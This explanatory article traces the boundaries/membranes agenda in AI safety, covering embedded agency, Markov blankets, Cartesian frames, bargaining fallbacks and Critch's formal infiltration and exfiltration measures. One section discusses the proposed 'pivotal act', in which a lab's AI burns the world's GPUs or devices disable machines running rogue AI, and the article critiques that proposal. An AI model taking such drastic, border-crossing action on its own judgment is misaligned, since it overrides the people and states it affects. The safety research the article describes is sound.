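# The boundaries and membranes research agenda in AI safety: origins and development since 2022

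## The problem of separating an agent from its surroundings, and earlier answers to it

The boundaries agenda is a small line of research in AI safety. Its members try to define mathematically where a living thing ends and its surroundings begin, and then use that definition to state what an AI system must not do. The agenda dates from July 2022, when Andrew Critch argued in *«Boundaries», Part 1* that most formal descriptions of rational agents leave out the boundary that every living system needs and has to maintain. His examples include cell membranes, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, digital firewalls and national borders. Some people prefer the word "membrane" because "boundary" also suggests a social rule about what one may say or touch, and Critch meant something less arbitrary.

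Critch acknowledged earlier work on where an agent ends. He named two exceptions to his complaint, both from research on embedded agency, and other people soon pointed him to more.

### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

A textbook decision problem has a list of acts and a function f that gives the value of each act's consequences. The rational agent picks the act with the highest value, written arg max f(a). To write down f, one must already have decided which part of the world is the agent, and must be able to vary the act while the rest of the world stays fixed. These requirements are harmless for a person choosing between two insurance policies, but they become a problem when the theory has to cover a machine that can read its own program or that shares the world with copies of itself.

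Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey that first appeared online in 2018, explain the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing in the game can reach his brain. The best formal model of Alexei is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so it needs more computing power than any environment it considers could contain. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic.

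Emmy, the other character, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed channels for input and output. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store an accurate model of it. She is made of the same material as everything else, so she can alter herself and other things can alter her. Even "choosing the best action" is hard to define for her, because her choice of action is itself a fact about the world.

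In a toy case of this problem, an agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. If it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the five, then taking the ten has probability zero, and calculating the expected value of taking the ten means dividing zero by zero. An agent that reasons by logical proof fares worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that searches for a proof of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y", and takes the five if it finds such a proof with x greater than y. Given enough time to search, it always takes the five. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that the agent can prove that taking the ten would yield nothing, and this statement is true only because the agent never takes the ten.

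When an agent has copies, its boundary can be drawn in more than one way. If two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, one of them may think its decision controls both robots, or only itself. Demski and Garrabrant say this depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself".

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had come to the same trouble earlier, from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, observed that the usual framework has the agent do its computing somewhere outside the environment, which makes it immortal. They moved it inside in two steps. In the first, the environment holds the agent's code and memory and may rewrite both. That already rules out a learner that does as well as every other learner in all environments in the long run, since for any agent one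 can write down an environment that always pays that agent 0 and pays all others 1. In the second step the environment does the agent's computing as well. Actions and observations then drop out of the equations, and what remains is the history of one patch of the world, π₁, π₂ and so on, with the value

V(π before t) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π before t) · [γₜ u(π up to t) + V(π up to t)]

Here ρ is the law governing the environment, u scores the history so far, and γₜ is the weight given to moment t. The designer chooses only the initial state of the patch, up to a maximum length.

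Orseau and Ring picture this as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its "heart", and it does well as long as the heart survives debris from outside. They note that once the automaton runs, the line between the agent and its surroundings may quickly blur or disappear. Where that line lies is one of the questions they say their framework allows one to ask, but they do not answer it.

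The difficulty remains. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove that AIXI fails as an embedded agent in the ways people commonly claim, mainly for a variant of AIXI that treats its own actions as part of what it has to predict.

### Conditional independence, Markov blankets and mutual information

Most later attempts to define a boundary rest on one idea from statistics, which a small example can explain. Suppose the weather is either cold or mild, an outdoor thermometer reads either low or high, and a heater switches on and off according to the thermometer. Half of all days are cold. The thermometer reads low on 90% of cold days and 10% of mild days. The heater has an unreliable switch, and comes on 90% of the time when the reading is low and 10% of the time when it is high.

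Somebody who knows only that the day is cold should expect the heater to be on with probability 0.82, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1. On a mild day the figure is 0.18. Weather and heater therefore depend on each other. But anyone who has seen a low reading on the thermometer should say 0.9, cold or mild, and news of the weather adds nothing. Statisticians call this conditional independence. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z when

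p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) · p(y | z)

for all values of the three.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in the 1980s for networks of variables with arrows running from causes to effects. A variable's Markov blanket is the smallest set of other variables that, once known, makes it independent of everything else in the network. It consists of the variable's parents (its direct causes), its children (its direct effects) and the children's other parents. The other parents are included because they affect what can be inferred about the variable from its children. For example, the temperature of a very well insulated room might depend on a heater controlled by an outdoor thermometer and on whether anyone has lit a fire. If the room is warm and there is no fire, the heater is probably on. The heater's blanket therefore contains the thermometer, the room temperature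 and the fire, but not the weather, which affects the heater only through the thermometer.

Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, stress that one can find a Markov blanket only after deciding what is inside it. For example, the thermometer is part of the heater's blanket, while the thermometer's own blanket is the weather and the heater. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer one starting point to another.

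Independence is all or nothing, and no real membrane seals perfectly, so one also needs a measure of leakage. Mutual information is the usual one. It states how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in bits, where one bit is the answer to an even yes-or-no question:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

For the weather and the heater it comes to about 0.32 bits. Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), asks the same once Z is known:

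I(X; Y | Z) = Σ p(x, y, z) · log₂ [ p(x, y | z) / (p(x | z) p(y | z)) ]

The conditional mutual information between X and Y given Z is zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. This is true of the weather and the heater given the thermometer reading. If frost gets into the heater's wiring, so that on cold days with a low reading the heater starts only half the time, the conditional mutual information rises to about 0.024 bits. The thermometer still screens the heater from the weather fairly well, and this value measures the dependence that remains.

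### Autopoiesis and active inference

Biologists thought about self-made boundaries long before AI researchers did. In the 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word autopoiesis, "self-production", for the way a living cell keeps making the parts that make it. *Multiscale integration*, a later article in this tradition, gives the idea in its simplest form, in which a cell emerges from a soup of molecules by assembling its own boundary and so gains an identity. The boundary separates the self-producing network from its chemical surroundings only as long as the cell keeps maintaining it.

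The neuroscientist Karl Friston joined this idea to Pearl's. *Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) divides the states of a system and its world into four groups. External states cause sensory states, sensory states influence internal states, internal states cause active states, and active states affect external states. The sensory and active states together form the Markov blanket. A cell's surface may be a Markov blanket, but a candle flame has none because the gas streaming off it destroys any pattern almost at once. Friston argues that any system with a blanket whose long-run averages converge will appear to minimise a quantity called free energy, an upper bound on how surprising its own states are. It will also appear to infer what lies outside it and act to hold itself together, which he calls active inference.

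The theory may apply to too many systems. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr, Friston and colleagues, 2018) admits that it applies to a pair of coupled pendulums, which few people would call autonomous. The paper therefore reserves autonomy for systems that can adjust how they are coupled to their environment.

Bruineberg and colleagues raise a more basic objection. In Friston's simulation of a primordial soup, particles interact at short range. He labels the eight most densely coupled particles "internal" and uses them to identify the blanket, which gives a result that looks like a cell with a membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that short-range forces and crowded particles made this result inevitable, and that Friston does not justify counting electrochemical influences while ignoring mechanical ones. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which belong to a scientist's model,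 from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to exist in the world. Friston blankets need extra assumptions that the mathematics does not supply. Anyone who hopes to forbid an AI system to cross a boundary is relying on Friston blankets, and so must supply those assumptions.

When Critch's first post appeared, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit commented that Friston's school and "the whole autopoiesis field" had understood the importance of boundaries all along. Critch agreed, but said this understanding had not reached the fields built on utility, such as economics and game theory. He wanted an account of boundaries for parties who choose, bargain and threaten. He also doubted that organisms minimise free energy.

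### Cartesian Frames

Scott Garrabrant proposed an answer from within AI safety in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020). He finds two faults in the usual models of agency. They take "agent" and "environment" as given, with a simple and stable exchange of inputs and outputs, and they fix one way of dividing the world into variables. His alternative lets one draw the line between agent and environment in many different ways in the same world and compare the results.

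The definition is short. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, start from a set W of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W is a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a world in W to each pair. One can draw it as a matrix. Their example is a driver choosing a road, where the numbers record how much she likes each outcome:

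| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If she discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather, her new frame has a third row. A map called a morphism sends each option in the old frame to its counterpart in the new one and leaves the outcomes unchanged. Morphisms can be used to define exactly when one agent is part of another, as a sales department is part of a company, or is a restricted version of another, as a person who has made a commitment is of their earlier self. Transposing the matrix swaps the agent and the environment, which the definition treats alike.

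A frame separates what an agent can choose from what it cannot. Critch thought this was almost exactly his own concept, but he wanted to include living systems that hardly act as agents, such as a country with an internally divided government. He also wanted boundaries that can bend, open and change over time, whereas the boundary in a frame is fixed. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), he divides what Garrabrant calls the agent into a boundary and an interior.

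Garrabrant replied with *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022), which distinguishes dividing up objects from dividing up states. One can pick out Canada by listing its atoms, and everything else is outside. But an algorithm, a gene or a meme has no fixed list of atoms, so separating it from the rest of the world requires breaking the world's possible states into factors, some of which belong to it. He thought the second approach was more general, and expected it to be needed more as "informational organisms" gained power over physical ones. He also described a "thick" version, in which inside and outside share a border and are independent once the border's state is known. This is close to a Markov blanket, though he avoided tying it to probabilities. Critch asked to keep the word "boundary" for both approaches, since social boundaries seldom follow the positions of particles, and Garrabrant agreed.

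### Object-capability security

Computer security offers more practical boundaries. Mark Miller, a computer scientist and senior fellow at the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, has worked on the object-capability model, which separates each process from every resource it has not been given. A program can use a file, camera or network connection only if it holds a reference to it, and it cannot forge references. A text editor given a reference to one document can change that document but cannot read or change anything else on the disk, even if its code is malicious.

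Chris Lakin, who did much to gather the agenda's scattered writings, connects this to living things in his 2023 *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*. He divides an agent's boundary into what only that agent can observe, which resembles permission to read, and what only that agent can control, which resembles permission to write. The analogy is good but limited, because engineers set the boundaries in a computer, whereas nobody has issued permissions for a human body or a village. Later authors therefore needed a way to find boundaries that already exist. Allison Duettmann, also of the Foresight Institute, later based safety proposals on the security approach itself.

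### "AI safety" and "existential safety"

The people in this history mostly use "AI safety" to mean the problem of preventing very capable, autonomous AI systems from doing grave harm. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch lists open problems in AI safety, including how to confine a system to restricted output channels and how to build one that cooperates when its makers try to correct it. According to Lakin, Miller instead thinks that the danger comes from gross imbalances of power and has little to do with AI as such, and that the remedy is good security.

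Existential safety is the narrower aim that humanity survives. Critch treats human extinction through AI as a question of whether certain boundaries hold, including those of human bodies, minds, territories and computer networks. David Dalrymple, who applied the idea to designing provably safe AI, asked for a deliberately modest safety property that would imply "(at least) nonfatality". According to the account of his plan that Lakin quotes, an AI system held to this standard could protect people from violence and pandemics, but probably not from cancer, which grows inside the boundary.

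## Critch's first argument: boundaries as a gap in bargaining theory (July and August 2022)

Critch approached AI safety through bargaining theory. In the index to his *«Boundaries» Sequence* (2022), he started from an idea he thought was missing in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. He planned to move on to some problems in the effective altruism movement, then to gaps in approaches to AI alignment, and finally to existential risk. Each topic would have its own post so that people could debate it separately. The *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* lists four posts by the spring of 2023, but two of them cover gaps in alignment approaches and none deals with existential risk alone.

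### What Critch counted as a boundary

Critch's first post, of 26 July 2022, gives six examples of boundaries: membranes, skin, fences, firewalls, national borders, and the separation between two social groups that have long kept apart. In each case, he wrote, some layer physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment.

Critch meant a layer that marks a real division in the world, not just any constraint or social norm. The system's own opinion about where it ends does not determine where that division is.

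Some norms protect such layers. Critch imagines Alex, who wants to hug his boss in a culture where people do not touch each other without consent. The boss's personal space is a boundary, and asking permission is the protocol for crossing it. In another example, Cory keeps his violent thoughts about his friend David to himself, which spares David from feeling threatened. Critch says one can draw this boundary around the violent part of Cory's mind, or around everything outside it that needs protecting. This example fits his warning badly, because only Cory's silence holds the thoughts in, and it is hard to say what real division in the world the boundary follows.

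### Why a bargain needs a fixed fallback

Game theorists usually describe a player's preferences with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. The standard axioms, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, do not fully determine these numbers. If u describes someone's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. For example, adding 100 to every number in a person's utility function changes none of their choices. So an agent's preferences do not determine which outcome counts as zero, the point at which the agent has neither gained nor lost.

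A second gap concerns prediction. Game theorists look for equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no player can do better by being the only one to change strategy. Results called folk theorems show that games often have a great many equilibria, especially when players meet repeatedly and build reputations, or can talk and make commitments. Two firms that deal with each other every month could settle into an even split, or into a lopsided one that the weaker firm accepts because refusing would bring years of retaliation. Since the theory permits both, it is little help in predicting which split the firms will reach or judging which they should.

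Bargaining theorists try to single out one outcome among those that nobody can improve on without making somebody else worse off, by adding axioms until only one is left. John Nash's solution, from 1950, maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for. Both start from a disagreement point d = (d₁, d₂), the utilities the parties fall back on if negotiation fails. This point supplies the missing zero from which each party can measure its gains. Negotiators call a party's fallback its BATNA, the "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".

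Critch objected that both solutions treat d as a constant, when in practice it depends on what happens during the talks. If someone makes an unacceptable threat in a business negotiation, you may have them arrested, whereas after an ordinary failure you would go home. Your response changes what the other side gets without a deal. Nash wrote about this limitation in 1953. Critch concluded that a fixed "walk-away price" makes sense only if each party has somewhere safe to walk away to, which for many people is their home.

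### A worked example

Suppose two people can earn 100 together if they agree how to divide it, and that the utility of each is simply the amount received. Nash's solution maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), where u₁ + u₂ = 100.

The two gains add up to 100 − d₁ − d₂ however the parties divide the money, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Each party therefore gets its fallback plus half of the surplus:

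u₁ = (100 + d₁ − d₂)/2

With this straight-line division, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same answer.

Now suppose the first person owns a workshop where she could earn 40 alone, while the second person would earn nothing alone. The surplus from working together is 60, so she gets 40 + 30 = 70. Then the second person threatens to smash most of her tools if the talks fail, which would leave her with 10.

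| Situation | Fallbacks (d₁, d₂) | First person gets | Second person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither can earn anything alone | (0, 0) | 50 | 50 |
| She has the workshop | (40, 0) | 70 | 30 |
| He threatens her tools | (10, 0) | 55 | 45 |
| The threat would also cost him 10 | (10, −10) | 60 | 40 |

The threat moves 15 from her to him without his having to carry it out. Even if carrying it out would leave him 10 worse off, he would still gain 10 by making the threat. In general, a believable threat benefits the person making it whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more. The formula gives a Nash solution for each disagreement point, but no reason to use 40 rather than 10. A strong enough lock on the workshop would provide a reason, as would a police force that the second person expects to turn up.

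Critch proposed looking for such protections in three places before the bargaining starts. Each party may have a physical boundary strong enough to let it disengage and live on what it has inside. If not, a social convention may protect the boundary. Failing that, one can ask whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which party they would turn out to be. If so, he thought, they might already count as having agreed, even though they never spoke.

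Critch called these "research ideas", and they leave many questions open. A boundary blocks only the threats that have to cross it. The second person in the example could ruin the workshop without going near it, by buying all the wood in town. The hypothetical agreement is the weakest of the three protections, because a party strong enough to break through any boundary has the least reason to care what it would have agreed to behind a veil of ignorance. Critch wanted his theory to apply to human extinction through AI, where one side might be that strong.

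He also applied the argument to war, in which states violate boundaries, or threaten to, and then negotiate new ones. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Critch's post, suggested that this creates a ladder of bargains. When one fails, the parties escalate and negotiate again from behind tighter and less comfortable boundaries. If he is right, a conflict may have several disagreement points, one for each bargain.

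### Can one do without a fixed fallback?

Critch mentioned one bargaining solution that does not take the disagreement point as given. Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai's "coco" value, short for cooperative/competitive, splits any two-player game into two parts. If A and B are the players' payoffs in money, then

A = (A + B)/2 + (A − B)/2

and likewise for B. In the first part both players have the same interests, so they choose whatever earns the most in total. In the second their interests are exactly opposed, and the result of that imaginary fight decides who pays whom. The method requires transferable utility, which means that the players can pay each other in something, such as money, that each values in proportion to its amount. Critch saw a difficulty here, since it seems to require comparing one person's utility with another's.

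John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that the method requires no such comparison. Money is enough, as long as the sums are small enough for utility to be roughly proportional to them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on the future of AI, answered that the sums are not small in the games that matter most, such as superintelligences deciding what to do with the cosmos. Wentworth agreed, but guessed that the method might still work under weaker conditions, perhaps with utility only a smooth function of money, though he had not looked into it. Kokotajlo said he hoped Wentworth was wrong.

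In the workshop example, the coco value follows the earlier formula, giving the first person 50 plus half the difference between the fallbacks, but each side now picks its fallback to do best in the fight. This rule rewards people for inventing nastier threats. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor points out that anyone who acquires a costless way of doing something the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid can demand $500 for not doing it.

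To fix this, Diffractor proposed counting only fallbacks that each party would choose once talks had failed, given what the other was doing. A man who would lose 10 by smashing the tools has no reason to smash them then, so his threat would not count. But there are usually many such pairs of fallbacks, and Diffractor knew no principled way to choose among them or to extend the idea neatly to larger groups. One commenter objected that a player who could choose its policy in advance might have good reason to commit to the threat. Another reader pointed to Critch's first post. Critch's approach instead starts from protections that already exist in the world, which might narrow the choice, but it would still need a rule for turning a fence or a custom into a number.

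### How new was the idea?

Kulveit, who had pointed to Friston and the autopoiesis literature, conceded that people in economics and game theory thought this way less often. Critch replied that in his title he had called boundaries a concept missing "from utility theory", not "from the mind of all of humanity". So they disagreed mainly about how broadly to read one sentence of the post.

Economists already knew that threats can move the disagreement point, as Nash's 1953 paper and the coco value both show, and they have continued to study the role of social norms. *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems* (Tatur, 2024) studies economies in which people can impose an outcome that breaks the prevailing norm, but only at a cost. Tatur works out which norms a society could sustain most easily. Depending on the assumptions about technology, the result is the Nash solution,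 the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution or an equal split of the money. This is close to Critch's case of a convention that protects the parties, though Tatur derives the outcome and Critch only sketches it. Critch's own contribution was to suggest that we can identify each party's fallback from the separations that keep living things alive. He stated this in words, without an axiom or a theorem, and did not define a boundary mathematically until October.

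### Effective altruists and other people's boundaries

In his second post, published on 6 August 2022, Critch moved from mathematics to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. He thought several of the movement's strengths and troubles came from the same tendency to overlook the boundaries of social systems, which he distinguished from a general habit of breaking norms.

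Critch began with jobs, which he defined broadly as whatever a person is responsible for watching and handling, including as a husband or a neighbour. Effective altruism had expanded people's jobs, for instance by persuading them that global poverty was partly their responsibility because they could give to an effective charity. Critch considered this a success, but he thought the same enthusiasm for breaking down boundaries had also weakened the one between work and private life, which may have led to burnout and frequent romances among colleagues.

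His most consequential example was the "pivotal act", a single drastic step by which one institution or AI system would make the world safe from later, more dangerous AI. In the second post, he says only that such a plan would violate many boundaries, and leaves the argument to his earlier writing. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022), Critch had considered the proposal that a laboratory use its AI to burn all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI systems. He argued that the laboratory would need staff willing to violate property laws and state borders, and that other laboratories would fear it and might race to carry out a pivotal act first. He preferred a "pivotal process", in which many companies and states each make part of the change. He imagined a much more secure internet with a network of devices that could use electromagnetic pulses to disable any machines that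 seemed to be running rogue AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had given the GPU example, asked who would run those devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had deliberately chosen a frightening example because vague plans sound gentler than they are. His questions expose a difficulty for an appeal to boundaries. Dividing the work among many institutions makes it less likely that any one of them seizes control, but the work would still cross the borders of countries that never consented.

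Critch also used boundaries to explain why AI companies resisted calls to take responsibility for the safety of the whole world. He suggested that doing so would feel to them like overstepping. Some readers thought profit was a simpler explanation and could not see what boundaries added. Another said the post had too many brief examples and should have connected one in depth to the game theory in the first post. Another asked where the membrane was in "work/life balance", and wanted to distinguish social boundaries, which resemble preferences, from the membranes that living things actively maintain. These criticisms are fair, since the post does not identify a disagreement point in any of its cases.

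Critch left the practical remedy open, but he proposed that effective altruists treat boundaries as basic, alongside beliefs and values. He also suggested they might replace "tractability", one of their three tests for choosing a cause, with "approachability", reasoning that people and institutions have to be approached rather than treated like an illness.

### The plan for Encultured AI

Two days later the idea appeared in the business plan of Encultured AI, a for-profit company with a public-benefit mission. Critch and Nick Hay had founded it to build a platform on which researchers could test AI systems for safety. They listed boundaries among the topics they thought research on existential safety had almost entirely missed. They argued that researchers who want an AI system to "minimize side effects" or avoid optimising too hard could often state that aim more exactly as respect for boundaries.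 They also believed the principles of respecting boundaries were simple enough to apply across species, and at scales from cells to societies.

Their best evidence for this came from the biologist Michael Levin. Neighbouring cells exchange signals through channels called gap junctions. Without altering any genes, researchers can make healthy cells form tumours by closing these channels, and make some cancerous cells behave normally again by opening them. The founders took this to show that cancer depends closely on how cells manage their boundaries. It also counts against any simple rule against crossing boundaries, because the healthy cells are the ones that let signals through. For larger animals, they cited the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who traced emotions such as fear, anger and playfulness to brain structures that mammals share. They suggested that some of these emotions help individuals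 manage the boundaries between them. They also mentioned people who had learned to live among lions or handle bees, but only as illustrations.

Encultured AI wanted human beings on the platform because a test of whether an AI system can align its values with another agent's is more informative when that agent is a person. The founders first considered paying participants, but settled on a product that people would use for its own sake and announced that they were building a video game. They conceded in the announcement that a game would not save the world. They wrote that saving it would take more control over the world than they were aiming to have, which is also what Critch disliked about pivotal acts. He later moved into health technology.

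## The formal definition of October 2022

Skin, fences and national borders have no obvious mathematical property in common. Critch proposed one in October 2022, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, where he defined a whole living system and let the boundary come out as one piece of it. A living system, in his sense, meets four conditions:

- (a) It is a part of the world.
- (b) It has a boundary that approximately cuts the causal links between its viscera and everything outside.
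- (c) The boundary has active features, which carry influence outward, and passive features, which carry it inward.
- (d) The boundary and the viscera together make decisions in a way that keeps all four conditions true.

Critch thought such systems worth singling out because they tend to last, so many of them exist. He called this "survival of the survivalists". He also wanted the definition to cover humanity as a single living system, which an AI should leave intact.

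### The world in four parts

Critch models the world as a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state. The state W is a complete description of the world at one moment, and a transition function T gives these probabilities. Together with a starting state, T determines a probability distribution over entire histories of the world, which Critch writes as φ. He admits that a single sequence of moments leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics, but does not think this makes the concept useless.

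He then splits W into four variables: the viscera V, the active boundary A, the passive boundary P and the environment E. Every state of the world must correspond to exactly one combination of the four, so that the split omits nothing and counts nothing twice. The variables need not be regions of space.

In a bacterium, V might be the chemistry inside the cell, P the receptors on its surface, A the whip-like tails it swims with, and E the surrounding water. Sugar in the water binds to a receptor, the receptor changes the chemistry, the chemistry changes how the tails turn, and the tails push the water. Each of these steps is an arrow from one variable now to another a moment later. Critch's diagram allows some arrows and leaves out four (a prime marks the next time step):

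| From, now | to V′ | to A′ | to P′ | to E′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viscera V | yes | yes | **no** | **no** |
| Active boundary A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Passive boundary P | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Environment E | **no** | **no** | yes | yes |

A gamma ray that passed through the membrane and broke the cell's DNA would be an arrow from E to V′, and a magnetic field that turned the tails from outside would be an arrow from E to A′. The other two missing arrows run outward from the viscera, which may change the environment and the system's own perceptions only by acting. For example, a person who wants to see something else has to turn her head.

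No real cell or person fits the diagram exactly, so Critch measures how far the world departs from it.

### Infiltration and exfiltration

Critch uses conditional mutual information for both directions. Infiltration is

Infil(φ) = Agg over t of I( (V′, A′) ; E | V, A, P )

and exfiltration is

Exfil(φ) = Agg over t of I( (P′, E′) ; V | A, P, E ).

Suppose someone knows the complete present state of the system, both inside and surface, and has to predict its viscera and actions one step ahead. Infiltration, given by the first formula, is the number of bits by which the prediction improves if she also learns the state of the environment. Exfiltration is how much better someone who knows the environment and the whole surface could predict what happens next in the environment if he also knew the system's inside.

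"Agg" stands for any way of combining the values for different times into one number, such as an average, an average that gives later times less weight, or a maximum. The choice matters. A single terrible breach in a million steps almost disappears from an average but may set the maximum. (Rare events, and agents that move, became the subject of later objections.)

Critch says an information boundary is perfect when both quantities are zero. He calls the realistic case an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is approximate because it allows some leakage, and directed because its inward and outward channels can be told apart.

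*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plain-language account of Critch's post from September 2023, gives everyday examples of influence crossing a person's boundary. Light reaches her brain through her eyes, and other people learn her thoughts from her words and actions. There is always some leakage, because viruses in the air may affect her in ways she cannot prevent, and her brain waves faintly affect the electromagnetic fields around her. People work to reduce this leakage, and may pay for better immunity or hide their intentions from a rival.

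### A leaking bit

A system with one bit in its viscera is enough to illustrate infiltration. Let the environment E be a fair coin toss, independent of V, A and P. At each step, with probability k, the environment overwrites the viscera bit with the value of E. Otherwise, the next viscera bit is random. The actions depend only on the system's own state.

Without knowing E, one can say nothing about the next viscera bit, so the uncertainty is one full bit. Anyone who knows E should guess that V′ equals E, and will be right with probability k + (1 − k)/2 and wrong with probability (1 − k)/2. The remaining uncertainty is H((1 − k)/2), where H is the binary entropy, the uncertainty in bits of a coin with the given bias:

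H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

Infiltration per step is therefore 1 − H((1 − k)/2). If the viscera bit instead keeps its old value whenever the environment does not overwrite it, infiltration is H(k/2) − H(k)/2.

| Chance k of overwriting | Infiltration if the bit is otherwise random | Infiltration if the bit otherwise keeps its value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | about 0.007 | about 0.05 |
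| 0.5 | about 0.19 | about 0.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For small k, infiltration in the middle column grows roughly with the square of k, so a one-in-ten chance of losing control of the bit produces less than a hundredth of a bit of infiltration. The same chance produces about seven times as much in the orderly system in the last column. Noise inside a system hides interference from outside, so anyone setting a safe limit on infiltration would have to know how noisy the system was to begin with.

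Infiltration also depends on how predictable the environment is. Suppose the environment overwrites the bit every time (k = 1), but E is 1 on 99% of steps. Infiltration then falls from 1 bit to about 0.08 bits. If E is always 1, infiltration is zero because observing E gives no new information, even though the system has no control over its own inside.

This is a known weakness of measures of this type. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) discusses transfer entropy, a close relative of infiltration that conditions on a variable's whole past, not only its present. If two variables copy each other's value at every step, transfer entropy is zero even though each completely controls the other, because each variable's own past already determines the value it will receive. Critch's formula correctly gives one bit when the viscera hold only the copied value. But if the inside and the outside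 each also keep a record of their own previous value, infiltration and exfiltration both drop to zero after the first step, even though each side still overwrites the other.

Infiltration is measured in terms of information, but Critch described the boundary as a causal separation. The two agree when the environment is varied and hard to predict, but they differ when something outside a system controls it in a steady, predictable way, as a jailer might control a prisoner.

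The length of a time step is a further difficulty, though Critch thought it was not crucial and that one could add a parameter for it later. If the steps are too long, the definition counts ordinary perception as infiltration. Suppose light takes one step to reach the eye and another to reach the brain. Someone who records the world at every step finds no infiltration, but someone who records only every second step finds that the present environment predicts the next recorded state of the brain, even given the present state of the eye, and so has to count sight as infiltration.

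### Decision rules

Condition (d) says that a living system makes decisions. Critch gives this a thin meaning. A decision rule is any function r that takes the present viscera, actions and perceptions and returns probabilities for the next viscera and actions:

r : (V, A, P) → probabilities for (V′, A′)

The environment is not an input to the rule. The rule could be a neural network with adjustable weights θ, in which case Critch writes it r_θ. It could update beliefs and then select an action with high expected utility or, more realistically in Critch's view, one that is good enough. He defines a matching "situation rule" for the other side, which takes A, P and E and returns probabilities for P′ and E′.

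Any decision rule will be somewhat wrong about a real organism. Critch measures this with a description error, DErr(T, r), which compares the predictions of the rule r with the world's true transition function T. He suggests calculating it with either the Kullback–Leibler divergence or the Wasserstein distance. The first is the average extra surprise, in bits, of someone who predicts with r while events follow T. The second is the least amount of shifting needed to turn one probability distribution into the other. His argument works with any measure that is zero exactly when the rule and the world agree.

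He draws the corollary that if a decision rule describes a system perfectly at all times, infiltration is zero. This follows almost directly from the definitions. The rule has no access to E, so if it still gives the right probabilities in every case, E makes no difference to the next viscera and actions once V, A and P are known, which means the conditional mutual information is zero.

With the Kullback–Leibler version one can say more. The average error of any rule at a given time splits into two parts:

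average error of r = infiltration + average divergence of r from the best possible rule

The best possible rule gives the true probability of each next state for an observer who cannot see the environment. In the example of the leaking bit, it always assigns probability 1/2 to each value, and its error is 1 − H((1 − k)/2), the same as the infiltration. Infiltration is thus the part of the error that no choice of rule can remove.

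Critch warned that a low description error shows only that the decision rule predicts what the system will do, not that the system decides well. For example, if a moth always flies into the lamp, a rule that predicts this has a very low error, even though the decision is bad for the moth.

### Rules that keep themselves true

To connect decisions to survival, Critch combines the description error over a period of time, again by taking an average or a maximum. If the result is small, he calls the rule a good fit for that period. A good fit implies that infiltration stayed low, so the boundary stayed more or less intact. Critch says it also implies that the system's choices did not make the rule a bad description of what came afterwards. In this sense, the system made "sufficiently self-preserving choices".

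The situation rule gives a parallel condition on the environment. If the rule remains accurate, exfiltration is low and the environment stays hospitable enough for the system to persist. Critch suggested this as a definition of having a niche. An organism survives if neither rule reduces its own or the other's future accuracy too much.

This definition is circular, as Critch acknowledged, because a living system makes decisions that perpetuate the sense in which it makes decisions. Mathematicians deal with such conditions by looking for a fixed point, something that a process turns back into itself. For example, a price is a fixed point of a market if traders who expect that price behave in ways that bring it about. Here, the fixed point would be a rule r_θ such that a system that follows it continues to follow it. The circularity is not a problem if a candidate rule is given, because one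 can run the world forward and measure the error. Critch did not prove that such rules exist in general, or say how to find one.

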